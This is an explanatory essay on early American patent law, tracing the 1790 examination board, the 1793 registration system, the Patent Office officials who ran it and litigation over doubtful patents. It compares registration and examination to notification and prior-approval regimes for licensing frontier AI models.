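# Registration and examination in early American patent law, and what they suggest for licensing AI models

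## What is the difference between registering a patent and examining it?

A patent is a government grant that gives an inventor an exclusive right over an invention for a fixed number of years. In 1790 Congress set up a system of examination, in which three senior officials judged each petition and could refuse it. In 1793 it replaced this with registration, which required the government to grant a patent to anyone who filed the right papers and paid a fee. Congress restored examination in 1836, and the Patent Office has examined applications ever since. Governments now face a related choice about whether developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models should only have to notify the authorities of a new model or should have to wait for their consent.

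### What an inventor gets and what an inventor owes

All three early laws capped the term of a patent at fourteen years, during which nobody else could make, use or sell the invention without the holder's consent. In return, the inventor had to file a written description of it, called a specification. The 1790 law, *An Act to promote the progress of useful Arts*, required enough detail for a skilled worker to build the invention, so that the public could have the full benefit of it once the patent ran out. One notice to applicants in the *Patent extracts from Journal of the Franklin Institute* (1828–1837) described a patent as a contract between the patentee and the public.

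The invention also had to be new and useful. To be new, under the U.S. Congress's *Patent Act of 1793*, it had to be "not known or used before the application". The meaning of "useful" was less clear. Judge Van Ness, in the Circuit Court, S.D. New York's *Thompson et al. v. Haight et al* (1826), wanted an invention to have some substantial merit beyond being new. Ten years later John Ruggles, the senator from Maine who led the reform of the patent law, considered it settled that "useful" excluded only harmful inventions, as he wrote in the *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239* (1836).

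In a registration system, the office grants a patent to anyone who files the right papers and pays, without judging the invention. A court judges it afterward, and only if a dispute brings the patent there. In substantive examination, officials check before granting a patent that the invention is new and meets the law's other tests. Congress changed who applied the tests and when, but the law required novelty, usefulness and a proper specification throughout, even in the decades when no official had the power to enforce the first two.

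Under registration, issuing a patent was what lawyers called a ministerial duty, an act that an official must perform once the formal conditions are met, with no room for judgment. In *Grant v. Raymond* (1832), Chief Justice Marshall reasoned for the U.S. Supreme Court that because the Secretary of State had no discretion over whether to issue a patent, a court had to be able to ask in any later suit whether the inventor had really met the conditions.

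### One stove under both systems

Suppose that Amos Pell, an ironfounder in Albany, designs a heating stove. He believes that two of its features are original: a flue that lets the smoke out at the side, and a sliding iron plate that lets the owner slow the fire. The sliding plate is new, but a foundry in Pennsylvania has sold stoves with side flues for years, and Pell has never heard of it. Pell is invented, but Van Ness did count at least sixty stove patents, and complained that some of them differed only in the number of plates or in the side where the smoke came out.

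Suppose Pell applies for a patent in 1825. He pays thirty dollars into the Treasury and swears that he believes he is the true inventor. He signs his specification before two witnesses, who attest it, and attaches drawings, along with a model if the Secretary of State thinks one necessary. A clerk writes out the patent. The Attorney General then has fifteen days to examine it, but only for conformity with the Act. Once the President and the Secretary of State have signed it and the seal is affixed, Pell holds a patent on both features.

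Nobody in this chain has had to ask whether side flues are new. The process could also be fast. Joseph Grant, the Rhode Island hatter whose patent was at issue in *Grant v. Raymond*, dated his petition 20 April 1825 and had his patent on 28 April. He was replacing an earlier, badly drafted patent for the same machine, so his case may have gone more smoothly than most. The 1793 law provided for one kind of conflict before grant, in which three arbitrators decided between pending applications that interfered with each other. Arbitration doesn't help here because the Pennsylvania foundry never applied for a patent.

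Pell's patent is tested only later, if it is disputed in court. Pell finds a shopkeeper in Philadelphia selling stoves with side flues and sues him for damages. The shopkeeper gives thirty days' notice of his defence and proves at trial that people were using such stoves before Pell's supposed discovery. The judge finds for the shopkeeper and declares the patent void, so it has no legal force even though the government granted it. Pell may also lose his rights to the sliding plate, because a patent could fail for claiming more than the inventor was entitled to.

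The shopkeeper could also ask a federal court to repeal the patent by swearing before the judge, within three years of the grant, that the patentee had obtained it by a false suggestion. *Thompson v. Haight* was such a case, over a patent for weaving carpets with a cotton or linen warp and a woollen filling. Winning a lawsuit did not always annul the patent, however. In *Grant v. Raymond* the justices held that a defendant who showed that the specification was inadequate won the case, but unless he also proved an intent to deceive the public, the patentee kept the patent and could sue other people.

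Suppose Pell instead applies in 1837, under the U.S. Congress's *Patent Act of 1836*. The fee for a citizen is still thirty dollars, but the oath is stricter. Pell must swear that he is the first inventor and that he does not believe anyone knew of or used the invention before. His specification must also point out exactly which parts he claims as his own. Unlike in 1825, the Commissioner of Patents, who heads the new Patent Office, then has the application examined against earlier inventions in the United States and against patents and printed publications from any country. The examiner finds the Pennsylvania flue.

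The Commissioner must tell Pell so and give him enough information and references to decide what to do next. Pell can withdraw his application, give up his model and get back twenty of his thirty dollars. He can narrow his claim to the sliding plate and swear a new oath. Or he can insist on both features. If the Commissioner still refuses, Pell can pay twenty-five dollars to have three disinterested people decide the case. The Secretary of State appoints them, choosing at least one, where practicable, for knowledge of the field. The Commissioner must follow the majority's decision.

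Pell would be sensible to drop the flue and accept a narrower patent, which is more likely to survive a lawsuit. Congress expressly left everyone free to contest a patent's validity in court, whatever the Patent Office or its appeal board had decided, so the 1836 system added a review before the grant and kept the one in court afterward. The examiners did refuse applications, both for things they knew to be old and for proposals that contradicted the established laws of mechanics and chemistry. In November 1837, the editor of the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, who was also one of the office's two examiners, wrote there that he expected a large class of applications to fail.

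### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Anyone who reviews applications can approve a bad one, and can refuse or delay a good one. Different people pay for each mistake.

When the government approved Pell's flue in 1825, it harmed people who had no part in the application. A shopkeeper who gets a threatening letter bearing the seal of the United States may well pay rather than hire a lawyer, and Ruggles thought people usually did. Someone who buys the right to sell Pell's flue in a distant county gets nothing for the money. The inventor of a truly original stove must either tolerate imitators who hold patents or fight them in one court after another, and Van Ness wrote of inventors ruined by such litigation.

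A wrongful refusal first harms the applicant, who, unlike the shopkeeper, knows at once what has happened and whom to blame. Delay does similar but smaller damage, since rivals can copy the stove while the application is pending. The public may also lose if disappointed inventors keep their methods secret, though that loss is hard to see and nobody complains about it.

The three laws treated this second mistake differently. In 1790 Congress gave a refused petitioner no appeal. In 1793 it nearly eliminated the mistake by giving nobody the power to refuse a patent on the merits, but accepted more of the first mistake as a result. By 1836 the reformers were worried about both. Ruggles feared that errors of judgment would wrong "honest and meritorious inventors", though he predicted that nineteen applicants in twenty would accept the Commissioner's opinion. The 1836 law addressed that fear with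 an appeal board and a twenty-dollar refund. To deal with delay, it also had the office date a patent back to the day of filing on request, by up to six months.

### Notifying the authorities and asking their permission

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define the category by the computing power used in training or the size of the developer. Under a notification regime, the developer must tell the authorities about such a model but needs no permission to release it. Under a prior-approval regime, also called licensing, nobody may train or release the model until an authority consents. Notification resembles patent registration, since officials receive papers without ruling on them, and prior approval resembles patent examination.

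An authority that licenses AI models can make the same two mistakes. If it approves a dangerous model, the people harmed may never have dealt with the developer. If it blocks or delays a safe one, the developer loses sales and the public goes without the model's benefits.

But a patent is a right to exclude others, while an AI licence is permission to act. In *Bloomer v. McQuewan* (1852), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a patent consists "altogether in the right to exclude". The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office still warns inventors that a patent gives them no right to make or sell anything. Congress had already applied this principle in the 1793 Act, under which someone who patented an improvement to another person's patented machine could not use the original machine, and the first inventor could not use the improvement.

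So Pell could cast and sell his sliding-plate stove without a patent, as long as he didn't infringe anyone else's. A slow examiner would have delayed his monopoly but not his sales. A developer who needs a licence for an AI model can't sell it until the licence is granted. Delays and wrongful refusals therefore do much more harm under licensing than they did under patent examination. A bad patent does its damage through legal claims, which a court can later reject, but a court can't undo everything a dangerous model might do after release.

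Actual systems rarely use only registration or only examination. *Making Patents* (Swanson, 2020), a history of the early patent bureaucrats, shows that officials did a lot of judging even though the law allowed none. William Thornton, who ran the patent office from 1802 to 1828, tried to refuse patents for old inventions. After several Attorneys General ruled that he had no such power, he kept warning applicants and sometimes wrote the word "alleged" into the patent. Checking an application's form could also involve judging its substance. In an *Opinion of the Attorney General of the United States* (1796), Charles Lee wanted a fuller specification from a Dr. Perkins, who treated patients by drawing pointed metal across the affected part. Lee asked how sharp the point should be, and worried that people who misunderstood the directions might do harm.

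It is therefore more useful to ask, about any system, what the applicant files, who judges it, by what standard, and whether the grant or release goes ahead or waits if the reviewer does not decide in time. The answer to the last question is the default rule.

| System | What the applicant files | Who judges beforehand | Standard | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent board, 1790 | A petition; the full specification only at grant | Any two of three senior officials | New, and "sufficiently useful and important" | No patent until two officials agree |
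| Registration, 1793 | Petition, oath, specification, drawings, fee | Nobody on the merits; the Attorney General on form | Papers conform to the Act | No patent until the Attorney General certifies the form, with fifteen days to do it |
| Examination, 1836 | The same, plus an exact claim and usually a model | The Commissioner and examiners, then an appeal board | New, useful and properly described | The application waits |
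| AI notification, pure form | Information about the model | Nobody | The filing is complete | Release goes ahead |
| AI prior approval, pure form | Evidence that the model meets the test | The authority | A safety test set by law | Release waits |

The default rule, meaning what happens if the authority does nothing, can matter more than whether a law is labeled notification or approval. A statute could require developers to file their safety tests sixty days before release and let the authority object within that time. This is formally notification, because developers don't need permission, but the authority can still stop a model. Another statute could require approval but treat thirty days of silence as consent. If the authority has too few people to read the filings, developers will release their models much as they would under notification.

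## Why did the United States stop examining patents in 1793?

Congress ended examination mainly because it had given the work to three of the busiest men in the government, who didn't have time for it. Historians agree on this, but disagree about whether inventors, tired of delays and refusals, also pushed for the change.

### The patent board

Under the law that Congress passed on 10 April 1790, inventors petitioned the Secretary of State (then Thomas Jefferson), the Secretary of War (Henry Knox) and the Attorney General (Edmund Randolph). Any two of them could grant a patent if they considered the invention "sufficiently useful and important", but Congress gave them no guidance on what met that standard. Their refusal was final.

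This resembled the older practice, in which the British crown and then the colonial and state legislatures granted patents as favours. Swanson notes that the board members ran two of the three executive departments and so could weigh an invention against the needs of the whole country. She suggests that Congress may also have wanted their technical knowledge. Legislators expected a gentleman in high office to follow the sciences, and engineering was part of a Secretary of War's work. The government had no technical library for the board to consult.

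According to *Thomas Jefferson and the Patent Act of 1793* (Walterscheid, 1998), the House wanted each petitioner to advertise in the newspapers for eight weeks, so that anyone who already knew of the invention could protest before the patent was granted. A Senate committee defended the idea with a case much like Pell's side flue. Something in common use in Massachusetts might be unknown in Virginia, where an honest person could patent it and then make trouble for people who had used it for years. Nathan Read, an inventor with his own petition, replied that only one person in a thousand would see the notice in time. He also feared that a notice detailed enough to be useful would help people steal the invention. The Senate struck out the requirement, which left three officials to find out for themselves whether an invention was new.

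### How the board examined an invention

Jefferson took the lead. The State Department's memorandum book lists only him and Knox at the meetings held between April and July 1790. In its first week the board asked Read for plans and descriptions of his inventions and then, after looking at them, for models. The 1790 Act required a full specification and models only when the patent was granted, and it did not provide for hearings, but the board demanded the papers early and called petitioners in to explain their inventions. When Robert Livingston of New York sent in drawings of a device for reducing friction, Jefferson answered in February 1791 that the board was "adhering to a general rule" in wanting a model, better drawings and a fuller description (*The Works of Thomas Jefferson*, 1904).

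These extra demands could cost more than the patent. The official fees were $3.70 plus ten cents for every hundred words of specification, so most patentees paid four or five dollars. A stagecoach seat from New York to Philadelphia could cost another five dollars, not counting food and lodging, and the trip could take two days. Some inventors would also have had to pay a craftsman to build the model.

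The trial of Jacob Isaacks's desalination process gives an idea of how much work a thorough examination took. Isaacks, from Newport, Rhode Island, had petitioned Congress for a reward. He claimed to have a secret mixture that would help turn eight of every ten pints of sea water into fresh water on a ship's stove, over the same fire that cooked the crew's food. The House sent his petition to Jefferson, who gathered David Rittenhouse, president of the American Philosophical Society, and two chemistry professors to watch the trial.

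Jefferson, as Secretary of State, reported the results to the House in November 1791 in his *Plan for Converting Salt Water into Fresh*. On 21 March, Isaacks distilled 32 pints of sea water with his mixture and got 31 pints of fresh water, using 51 pounds of hickory over 7 hours and 24 minutes. The next day the group repeated the run without the mixture, using the same still and furnace and wood from the same pile. They got 31 pints again, taking 11 minutes longer but burning 10 pounds less wood. In a second pair of runs on different apparatus, the results with and without the mixture were almost identical, differing by one minute and half a pound of wood.

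So Isaacks could make fresh water, but his mixture contributed nothing. Jefferson also surveyed attempts at desalination back to the sixteenth century, and he found that in 1762 a Dr. Lind had shown plain distillation was enough. Jefferson recommended printing instructions on the back of every ship's clearance papers so that sailors would learn the method.

Monticello's *Patents*, an article from the museum at Jefferson's home, lists Isaacks among the people who were denied a patent, though his petition was for a reward. The case is still a fair example of the work needed to judge an invention properly. It took a search of earlier work, five distillations, three expert witnesses and, eight months later, a report from a cabinet secretary. Isaacks, waiting in Philadelphia, complained that the delay was "very distressing" because he was poor.

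The board did much worse with steamboats. John Fitch, James Rumsey, Nathan Read and John Stevens had applied for patents on what looked like the same idea, and the 1790 Act contained no procedure for deciding who had come first. The board set a hearing for the first Monday of February 1791. In late January its clerk wrote to Fitch that the hearing had been cancelled, because a new patent bill was before Congress and the board preferred to wait for it. Congress adjourned without passing one. In April the board took the matter up again, and Jefferson argued that it had no authority to settle priority. On 26 August 1791 the board gave each of the four men a patent.

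It was now unclear to investors who owned the rights to the steamboat. Fitch's backers soon left him, and Swanson, drawing on the work of the historian Frank Prager, describes a period of confusion in which nobody, including the four patentees, improved the technology. Fitch believed that Jefferson had favoured Rumsey. In 1792 he deposited his papers with the Library Company of Philadelphia, to be opened after his death, hoping they would prove it.

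### What the numbers can and cannot show

The board issued about 57 patents in a little under three years. The only surviving list of applications has at least 114 from the first two years, and 49 of them (43 per cent) led to patents. The true share was probably lower, because the list covers petitions under consideration in March 1792 and omits any the board had already rejected. Monticello counts 3 patents in 1790, 33 in 1791 and 11 in 1792. The drop in 1792, the last full year, is consistent with a board that had run out of time, although nobody knows how many petitions arrived that year.

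Swanson doubts that the three-member board refused more than half of the petitions it saw because the inventions weren't important enough. Very few of the board's records survive, and none describe its deliberations, so a petition that didn't lead to a patent may not have been refused. Some petitioners may have given up when the board asked for a model. Others may have described things that were old or did not work, since the surviving petitions tend to dwell on an invention's benefits and say little about its mechanism. Swanson suggests the board may have spent most of its effort checking that inventions were new and would work, much as later examiners did. The steamboat patents support her reading, because officials trying to pick out the most valuable inventions would hardly have approved all four.

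Jefferson recalled two decades later that the board had turned its decisions into rules. These rules denied patents for a new use of a known machine, a change of material, or a mere change of form. All three later became part of American patent law. But Walterscheid notes that none appears in the patent bill Jefferson drafted while the board was sitting, where they would have been useful. He thinks the board adopted them only late in 1792, after Joseph Barnes, Rumsey's attorney, had proposed them. If he is right, the board worked without settled rules for most of its existence and had to think through each petition afresh.

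### Who wanted the change

Jefferson wanted to stop examining patents. In June 1790, two months into the job, he had written to a friend that the new law had "given a spring to invention beyond my conception". But by 1 April 1792 he was begging Hugh Williamson, the North Carolina congressman who chaired the House committee on patents, to take the work away from him. Of all his duties, he wrote, it was the one that "cuts up his time into the most useless fragments". The inventions needed a great deal of study and he had no time for it, so he had been forced to give "undue & uninformed opinions on rights often valuable". He also told Williamson that fixed rules would be more likely to produce justice without favouritism.

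Congress had begun looking for a replacement long before that letter. On 9 December 1790, eight months after the law passed, the House appointed a committee to amend it. Bills introduced in February 1791 and March 1792 lapsed. A third, introduced on 10 December 1792, became law on 21 February 1793.

Walterscheid argues that inventors were unhappy too. They had to wait and to answer the board's demands for more information, and fewer than half of them got a patent. Those who did often objected to the wording. State Department clerks wrote the description in each patent and condensed it into one paragraph, which inventors complained made their rights too narrow. A court later struck down one of the board's patents because the clerks had not properly recited what the inventor's petition claimed.

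Swanson finds "little evidence" that many inventors pressed for a new law, except for the steamboat men. In his 1792 pamphlet, the *Treatise on the justice, policy, and utility of establishing an effectual system*, Barnes argued that inventors had no secure property under the existing law. He also attacked the bill of March 1792, which would have spent the patent fees on importing useful arts and machines from abroad. He was outraged that American inventors should pay for European ones.

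The two historians disagree less than they first appear to. Walterscheid himself thinks the board's shortage of time did more than anything else to persuade Congress, and he is inferring when he writes that delays "must have been highly frustrating." Neither historian names an inventor who asked Congress to stop examining patents. The surviving complaints are about weak patents, narrow descriptions and the steamboat decision, all of which could have been fixed while keeping an examination. In 1789, Rumsey had suggested to Jefferson a board of experts with the power to refuse a patent. But with so few records, the lack of complaints from ordinary petitioners doesn't prove that they were content, and Isaacks was probably not the only one who resented the wait.

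The lack of a procedure for rival claims played a smaller part in the repeal. Congress set up its committee before the board tried and failed to settle the competing steamboat claims, so that failure can't have started the reform. It did affect the new law, though. Both the bill of March 1792 and the Act that followed included a way to decide priority.

### Jefferson's draft bill

Besides asking for relief, Jefferson wrote his own bill. An inventor would pay a fee into the Treasury and deposit a description, drawings and models with the Secretary of State, who would issue a certificate without anyone first judging the invention. The inventor would then have an exclusive right for fourteen years.

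But the bill required inventors to file copies of the papers with the clerk of every federal district court, and publish them three times in a newspaper in each district, before they could enforce the right. Anyone who later bought the right had to do the same. Jefferson said the purpose was to warn the public what they could not copy. Because the mail was unreliable, an inventor could be sure of meeting the requirement only by travelling to every district or sending an agent.

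Fitch protested on 10 February 1791, three days after a patent bill reached the House. He wrote that he had not imagined he would have to "go all the way from Kentucky to Cape Cod" to publish his inventions and pay fees at every stop. He thought Rumsey was behind the bill.

Fitch's petition also helps to date Jefferson's draft. The editors of Jefferson's papers date it to December 1791, because Jefferson listed it under that month in a summary of his letters, and Swanson follows them. Walterscheid argues for February 1791. Fitch was objecting to a provision that appears in the draft, and Jefferson told Livingston on 4 February that a bill was ready for "altering the whole train of business". The draft also lacks any procedure for rival claims, which would be odd if Jefferson had written it after the steamboat dispute. Walterscheid's case seems stronger, and if he is right, Jefferson was trying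 to get out of examining patents less than a year after he started.

Jefferson did not want every invention to be protected, however. Under his draft, a person sued for copying could win by proving that the invention was "so unimportant and obvious" that it deserved no exclusive right. Walterscheid believes this was the first American appearance of an idea now basic to patent law, that an invention must be more than an obvious step from what people already know. The defence also kept a version of the 1790 test. The board had judged whether an invention was important enough before granting a patent, and Jefferson would have let a jury judge this afterwards, if anyone sued. Another defence would have protected a copier who did not know that the right existed, which helps to explain why he wanted so much advertising.

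The draft was hard on inventors, and Jefferson had opposed giving Congress the power to grant patents at all. Walterscheid thinks Jefferson mainly wanted to free up his time, and that he also wanted fewer patents but didn't want to be the person who refused them. He doesn't think Jefferson meant to sabotage the system.

Jefferson also lost an argument with Williamson's committee over whether outsiders should be able to sue to cancel a patent. The 1790 Act allowed this for one year after the grant. In November 1791 Jefferson argued that only someone the patentee had sued should be able to challenge the patent. He reasoned that if the first verdict in the patentee's favour bound everybody, the patentee would arrange for a friend to bring a weak case and lose it. If it bound nobody else, challengers could keep suing until they found one jury in a hundred that was biased or ignorant enough to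 decide against the patentee. Congress kept the suits and extended the period to three years.

### What Congress passed in 1793

In the new law, Congress followed Jefferson on the main point, making patent grants automatic, and dropped the words "sufficiently useful and important." It replaced the board's judgment with several safeguards, most of which put the burden on the applicant.

The first was the oath that Pell swore, which left applicants to judge whether their own inventions were new. The second was the specification. Petitioners had given the old board thin descriptions until it asked for more, but now they had to file a full one before the grant. For a machine, they also had to explain its principle and the different ways they meant to apply it. The board had improvised the practice of asking for details early, and Congress made it law.

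The patent fee rose to thirty dollars, six or seven times the previous cost. Swanson compares this to English practice, where a high price encouraged inventors to consider whether an invention was worth patenting. The money helped pay the clerks at the State Department, which processed the applications.

Congress provided arbitration for conflicts like the one over the steamboat. When two applications conflicted, each applicant chose one arbitrator and the Secretary of State chose a third. An applicant who refused to choose lost the patent to the other side. If there were more than two rivals and they couldn't agree on a panel, as might well have happened with Fitch and the others, the Secretary could appoint all three arbitrators. Their decision was final only for granting the patent. Arbitration would have ended Fitch's four-way contest with one patent, or at least a ruling, but only if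 someone in the State Department had noticed that the applications overlapped.

Other changes adjusted the law to the loss of examination. Under the 1790 Act, courts had presumed that a patent's holder was the first and true inventor unless the other side disproved it. Congress dropped that presumption in 1793, which was sensible because nobody now checked the claim before a patent was granted. It also wrote into the law the defence that Pell's shopkeeper used, that the invention had been in use earlier, and added the defence that a printed work had already described it. The statute adopted the board's rule that changing only the form or proportions of a machine is not a discovery. It also limited patents to citizens, whereas the 1790 Act had been open to "any person".

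| Question | 1790 Act | Jefferson's draft | 1793 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone judge the invention before the grant? | Yes, a board of three | No | No |
| Cost to the inventor | About $4–5 | A fixed fee, amount left blank, plus filing and advertising in every district | $30 |
| Who describes the invention in the grant? | State Department clerks | The applicant | Drawn from the applicant's papers |
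| Rival applications | No procedure | No procedure | Three arbitrators |
| Obviousness as a defence in court | No | Yes | No |
| Suit by an outsider to cancel the patent | Within one year | Not allowed | Within three years |

The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1966 and 1980 that Jefferson wrote the 1793 Act. By 1989 it said only that he had played a large role in drafting it, and Walterscheid thinks even that claim should be treated with caution. Congress adopted Jefferson's proposals for automatic grants, a single fee paid into the Treasury, the applicant's own description, and patents for chemical mixtures (legally, "compositions of matter"). It dropped his advertising rules and his obviousness defence, and it rejected his plan to keep specifications closed to the public until the patent expired. There is no record that he tried to influence the bill after April 1792.

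Congress could have kept examination and assigned it to people with the time and training for it. Jefferson later came to agree. In 1813, after two decades of automatic grants, he wrote that a board of professors would know more about inventions than judges did, and that "a previous refusal of a patent" would better protect citizens from lawsuits. He did not mention the bill he had drafted, and blamed the end of examination on England's example of leaving such questions to judges.

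## What happened when anyone who paid the fee could get a patent?

The number of patents grew quickly, from 22 granted in 1794 to 586 in 1833, and many of them covered things that people already used. Officials had no legal power to stop bad patents, though one official tried for 25 years. Courts could stop them, but a lawsuit took time and money, and many people preferred to give the holder of a doubtful patent what he asked for.

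### William Thornton's office

The thirty-dollar fee seems to have discouraged some inventors at first, but by 1801 the number of patents granted each year had doubled to 44, as Swanson notes. Until 1802 a single State Department clerk did all the patent work, and the records filled no more than a dozen pigeonholes, according to a history of the office on IP Mall, an online archive of patent documents. The staff wrote out each patent by hand and sent letters to any applicant who had left something out.

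In 1802 James Madison, then Secretary of State, made William Thornton the first federal employee to work on patents full time. Thornton had trained as a physician and won the competition to design the Capitol. He and Madison were neighbours and owned racehorses together, which may help explain how he kept the job through twenty-six years of arguments with his superiors. He had also invested in John Fitch's steamboat company, and had watched the patent board give Fitch and three rivals a patent each. According to *William Thornton*, a short biography from the USPTO, he had no assistant until 1810, and the number of patents granted each year quadrupled during his tenure.

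The 1793 Act still left him to decide whether an invention needed a model and whether two applications interfered with each other, though Congress had not defined interference. He therefore had to read the applications and compare them with others, often from memory because his records were behind. In December 1804 he told John Quincy Adams that "almost all the applications for Patents" were not new.

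The superintendent of the Patent Office refused some applications. Applicants complained to the Secretary of State, and more than one Attorney General ruled, in *Nourse's Case* in 1822 and again in 1831, that nobody in the executive branch could turn away a person whose papers were in order. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Grant v. Raymond* in 1832, where Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the Secretary of State "can exercise no judgment on the question whether the patent shall be issued".

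Besides writing "alleged" into patents he distrusted, Thornton sometimes listed earlier inventions on the back of the document. He also continued to refuse some applications. IP Mall's *Patent Office Correspondence 1814-36*, a set of notes from a letter book that has since disappeared, records that he turned down a Mr. Sealy in May 1827, five years after *Nourse's Case*. Sealy wanted a patent for decorating cider and beer pumps with glass ornaments instead of metal ones. Thornton called this contrary to law, but it broke only the old patent board's rule against patenting a change of material, which Congress had never enacted. Later that year, a Mr. Benham appealed to the Secretary of State because Thornton would not let his patent include principles that Thornton considered common knowledge.

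Thomas Fessenden, a lawyer who wrote the first American treatise on patents, *An Essay on the Law of Patents for New Inventions* (1810), also wanted the office to check inventions more carefully. He called patents for old inventions an abuse because they deceived the public. Thornton agreed that they did, but he worried more about the real inventors who had to fight such patents in court. He told Secretary of State Robert Smith in 1810 that he did this work perhaps more from conscience than from official duty.

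Many of the practices he improvised were sensible. He printed a booklet telling applicants how to prepare their papers, accepted early notices of unfinished inventions (called caveats), and let patentees exchange a faulty patent for a corrected one. Congress later wrote the last two practices into law.

But Thornton was also an interested party. He granted patents to himself and named himself as co-inventor on others. In 1811 he drew up a protest claiming that Robert Fulton's steamboat patent was not new, although he had invested in Fitch's boat and considered himself a steamboat inventor. He may have been right about Fulton. But Congress had given him no power to refuse patents, and had made no rules for how he should use such a power. An applicant had no standard to point to and no board to appeal to, and could only complain to the Secretary of State.

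### The fight over copies

Thornton would not give anyone a copy of an unexpired patent unless the patentee agreed. The 1790 Act had opened patents to the public, but the 1793 Act left that provision out, and he took this to mean that he owed copies only to the parties in a lawsuit. He thought infringers could use a specification to copy the invention and set up a business in a distant state, where the inventor might never hear of it. They might also swear that the invention was theirs and apply for their own patent, which Thornton would have to grant. His secrecy was therefore partly a response to registration, since withholding the design was a way to hinder copyists whose applications he couldn't refuse.

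The policy hurt the public, which now had to wait until a patent expired to read the description it had been promised. It was also unfair to people like Pell's shopkeeper. If Pell had written to him demanding payment for the side flue, the shopkeeper could not have read the patent to see what it covered unless Pell agreed or sued him.

In 1809 the Attorney General told Thornton to give copies to anyone who paid for the copying, and an opinion of 1812 repeated the instruction, but Thornton kept refusing. In 1824 he faced a stronger opponent, the Franklin Institute, a new Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, whose well-connected members wanted to publish patents in its journal. He held out for months, and in 1825 he obtained an opinion from the Attorney General that the office could decline to copy other people's patents. But Henry Clay, the Secretary of State, intervened,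 the dispute reached President John Quincy Adams, and Thornton gave way.

The records he had been guarding were in poor condition. A House committee reported that the office had not entered any of the patents issued between 1802 and 1825 in a record book, though the law required it. One of the recording clerks sent the report to Clay in March 1827. An inventory in 1829 found that the drawings for 249 patents issued since 1816 were missing. Under registration, a court might have to judge a patent years after the grant, and it needed the original papers to do so.

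Thornton's checking was patchy as well. In July 1824 his office gave a patent to Nathaniel Sylvester, a newly arrived Englishman, without telling him about a patent that James Puglia, a language teacher near Philadelphia, had held for two years. Puglia thought the two patents covered the same thing. When he complained, Thornton replied that the office would issue a patent even if it knew of a conflict with an earlier one. By then Thornton was granting about two hundred patents a year, and in 1826 he told Clay that the work grew faster than the number of applications, because each application had to be compared with everything before it.

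### Jones and Craig

Thornton died in March 1828, and Clay replaced him with Thomas Jones, a former professor of chemistry who edited the Franklin Institute's journal. Jones accepted the law as it stood. That November he published a notice to applicants in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* explaining that a patent was a right that "the officers of government have no power to withhold". If one person received a patent today, he wrote, someone else could receive one for the same thing tomorrow, and a court and jury would have to decide whether either was valid.

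Jones read the applications anyway. When he recognised an old invention, he advised the applicant to withdraw rather than spend more money on a worthless patent. This was legal and probably spared some honest people a mistake, but it did not stop applicants who wanted the government's seal to frighten customers. The journal also began to print notices of all new patents, so readers could learn what others had claimed. In 1830, the year after he left the office, Jones wrote that most patents were for things "either old or frivolous", according to USPTO's *Thomas P. Jones*. His opinion carries some weight because he had seen far more patents than any judge, though he published no count.

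Jones held the post only briefly. William Elliot, the chief clerk, had expected to succeed Thornton. He accused Jones of printing specifications in the journal without paying the copying fee, and of keeping gifts of money that applicants sent with their papers. Jones denied keeping any gifts and said that publishing the specifications served patentees and the public. In June 1829 Martin Van Buren, the new Secretary of State, moved Jones to another clerkship and put John Craig, a teacher from Baltimore, in charge of the office.

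Craig did not read the specifications. According to USPTO's *John D. Craig*, he reportedly believed that an applicant who had paid the fee should get a patent even if the papers were nonsense. One of his clerks, Robert Mayo, described two specifications by a Mr. Tompkins of Alabama as no better than the "incoherent jargon" heard in a lunatic hospital, and said the office had granted patents on them anyway. Mayo was quarrelling with Craig over Mayo's attendance at the time, so he had reason to make the office look bad. But his story fits Craig's reading of the law, which the Supreme Court largely shared.

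The Act still required arbitration between applications that interfered with each other, and Craig could not properly identify these conflicts without reading the applications. Swanson, following Walterscheid, says that Craig failed to declare such conflicts and that more invalid patents resulted.

In other ways Craig was a better registrar than Thornton. He arranged the models and drawings by subject, which may have been the first such classification in the United States, and any visitor could read the papers of a granted patent. He insisted that applicants submit the materials the statute required, such as samples of the ingredients in a chemical mixture. In April 1830 he objected to giving patents to foreigners who sent no model, because later applicants needed the models to learn what already existed. An inventor who searched for earlier patents in Craig's time therefore had a reasonable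 hope of finding them, but nobody in the office would do the search for him.

In January 1831 Craig reported to the government that people often demanded patents for things without "the shadow of claim to originality", and that he could not refuse them. Most citizens, he wrote, would rather submit than go to court to defend their right to use what had always been common property. He added that swindlers even sold rights under expired patents. He wanted a higher fee, which he thought would discourage the worst applications, and a yearly list of expired patents, but he didn't ask for the power to examine applications.

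Applicants' fees were more than enough to pay for examination, but Congress had neither authorised it nor provided the staff. In 1833 the office took in $17,580 in patent fees and spent $7,575 on clerks and other expenses, leaving a surplus that would have paid twelve more clerks at the $800 a recording clerk earned. Craig calculated that the office had given the Treasury more than $110,000 beyond its costs since it began, and he complained that Congress had never meant it to be a source of revenue.

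The Secretary of State dismissed Craig in January 1835 after complaints about Craig's conduct. James Pickett, a former diplomat, ran the office for the next three months. He had no technical training and reportedly left it to Charles Keller, the office machinist, to warn applicants whose inventions were not new.

### Attacking a patent in court

A defendant could prove earlier use, as Pell's shopkeeper did, or show that the patentee had taken the invention from its real inventor or that the specification contained too much or too little. The statute also required a defendant who attacked the specification to prove an intent to deceive. Judge Van Ness of the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York called this requirement "pernicious," and the Supreme Court later softened it in *Grant v. Raymond*.

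Even what counted as new was unsettled. Fessenden held that an invention was new if nobody had used it before the patentee invented it, and Van Ness complained that a federal court in another circuit had supported this view. Van Ness thought the invention had to be new on the day of the application. Suppose Pell had designed his sliding plate in 1815, half the stove makers in Albany had copied it by 1820, and he applied in 1825. Under Fessenden's rule Pell could have a valid patent and sue them all, but under Van Ness's rule he had waited too long. Van Ness also pointed out that a dishonest patentee could claim to have made the discovery thirty or forty years earlier, when hardly anyone could prove what had or hadn't been in use.

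The confusion hurt patentees too. Some judges said that a patentee who found a mistake in his specification could surrender the patent and take out a corrected one. In August 1830 a correspondent complained to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* that people had done so, paying a second thirty dollars, and that other judges had then held the new patents void. The Supreme Court accepted corrected patents in *Grant v. Raymond*, and in July 1832 Congress passed a law allowing them, almost forty years after the Act.

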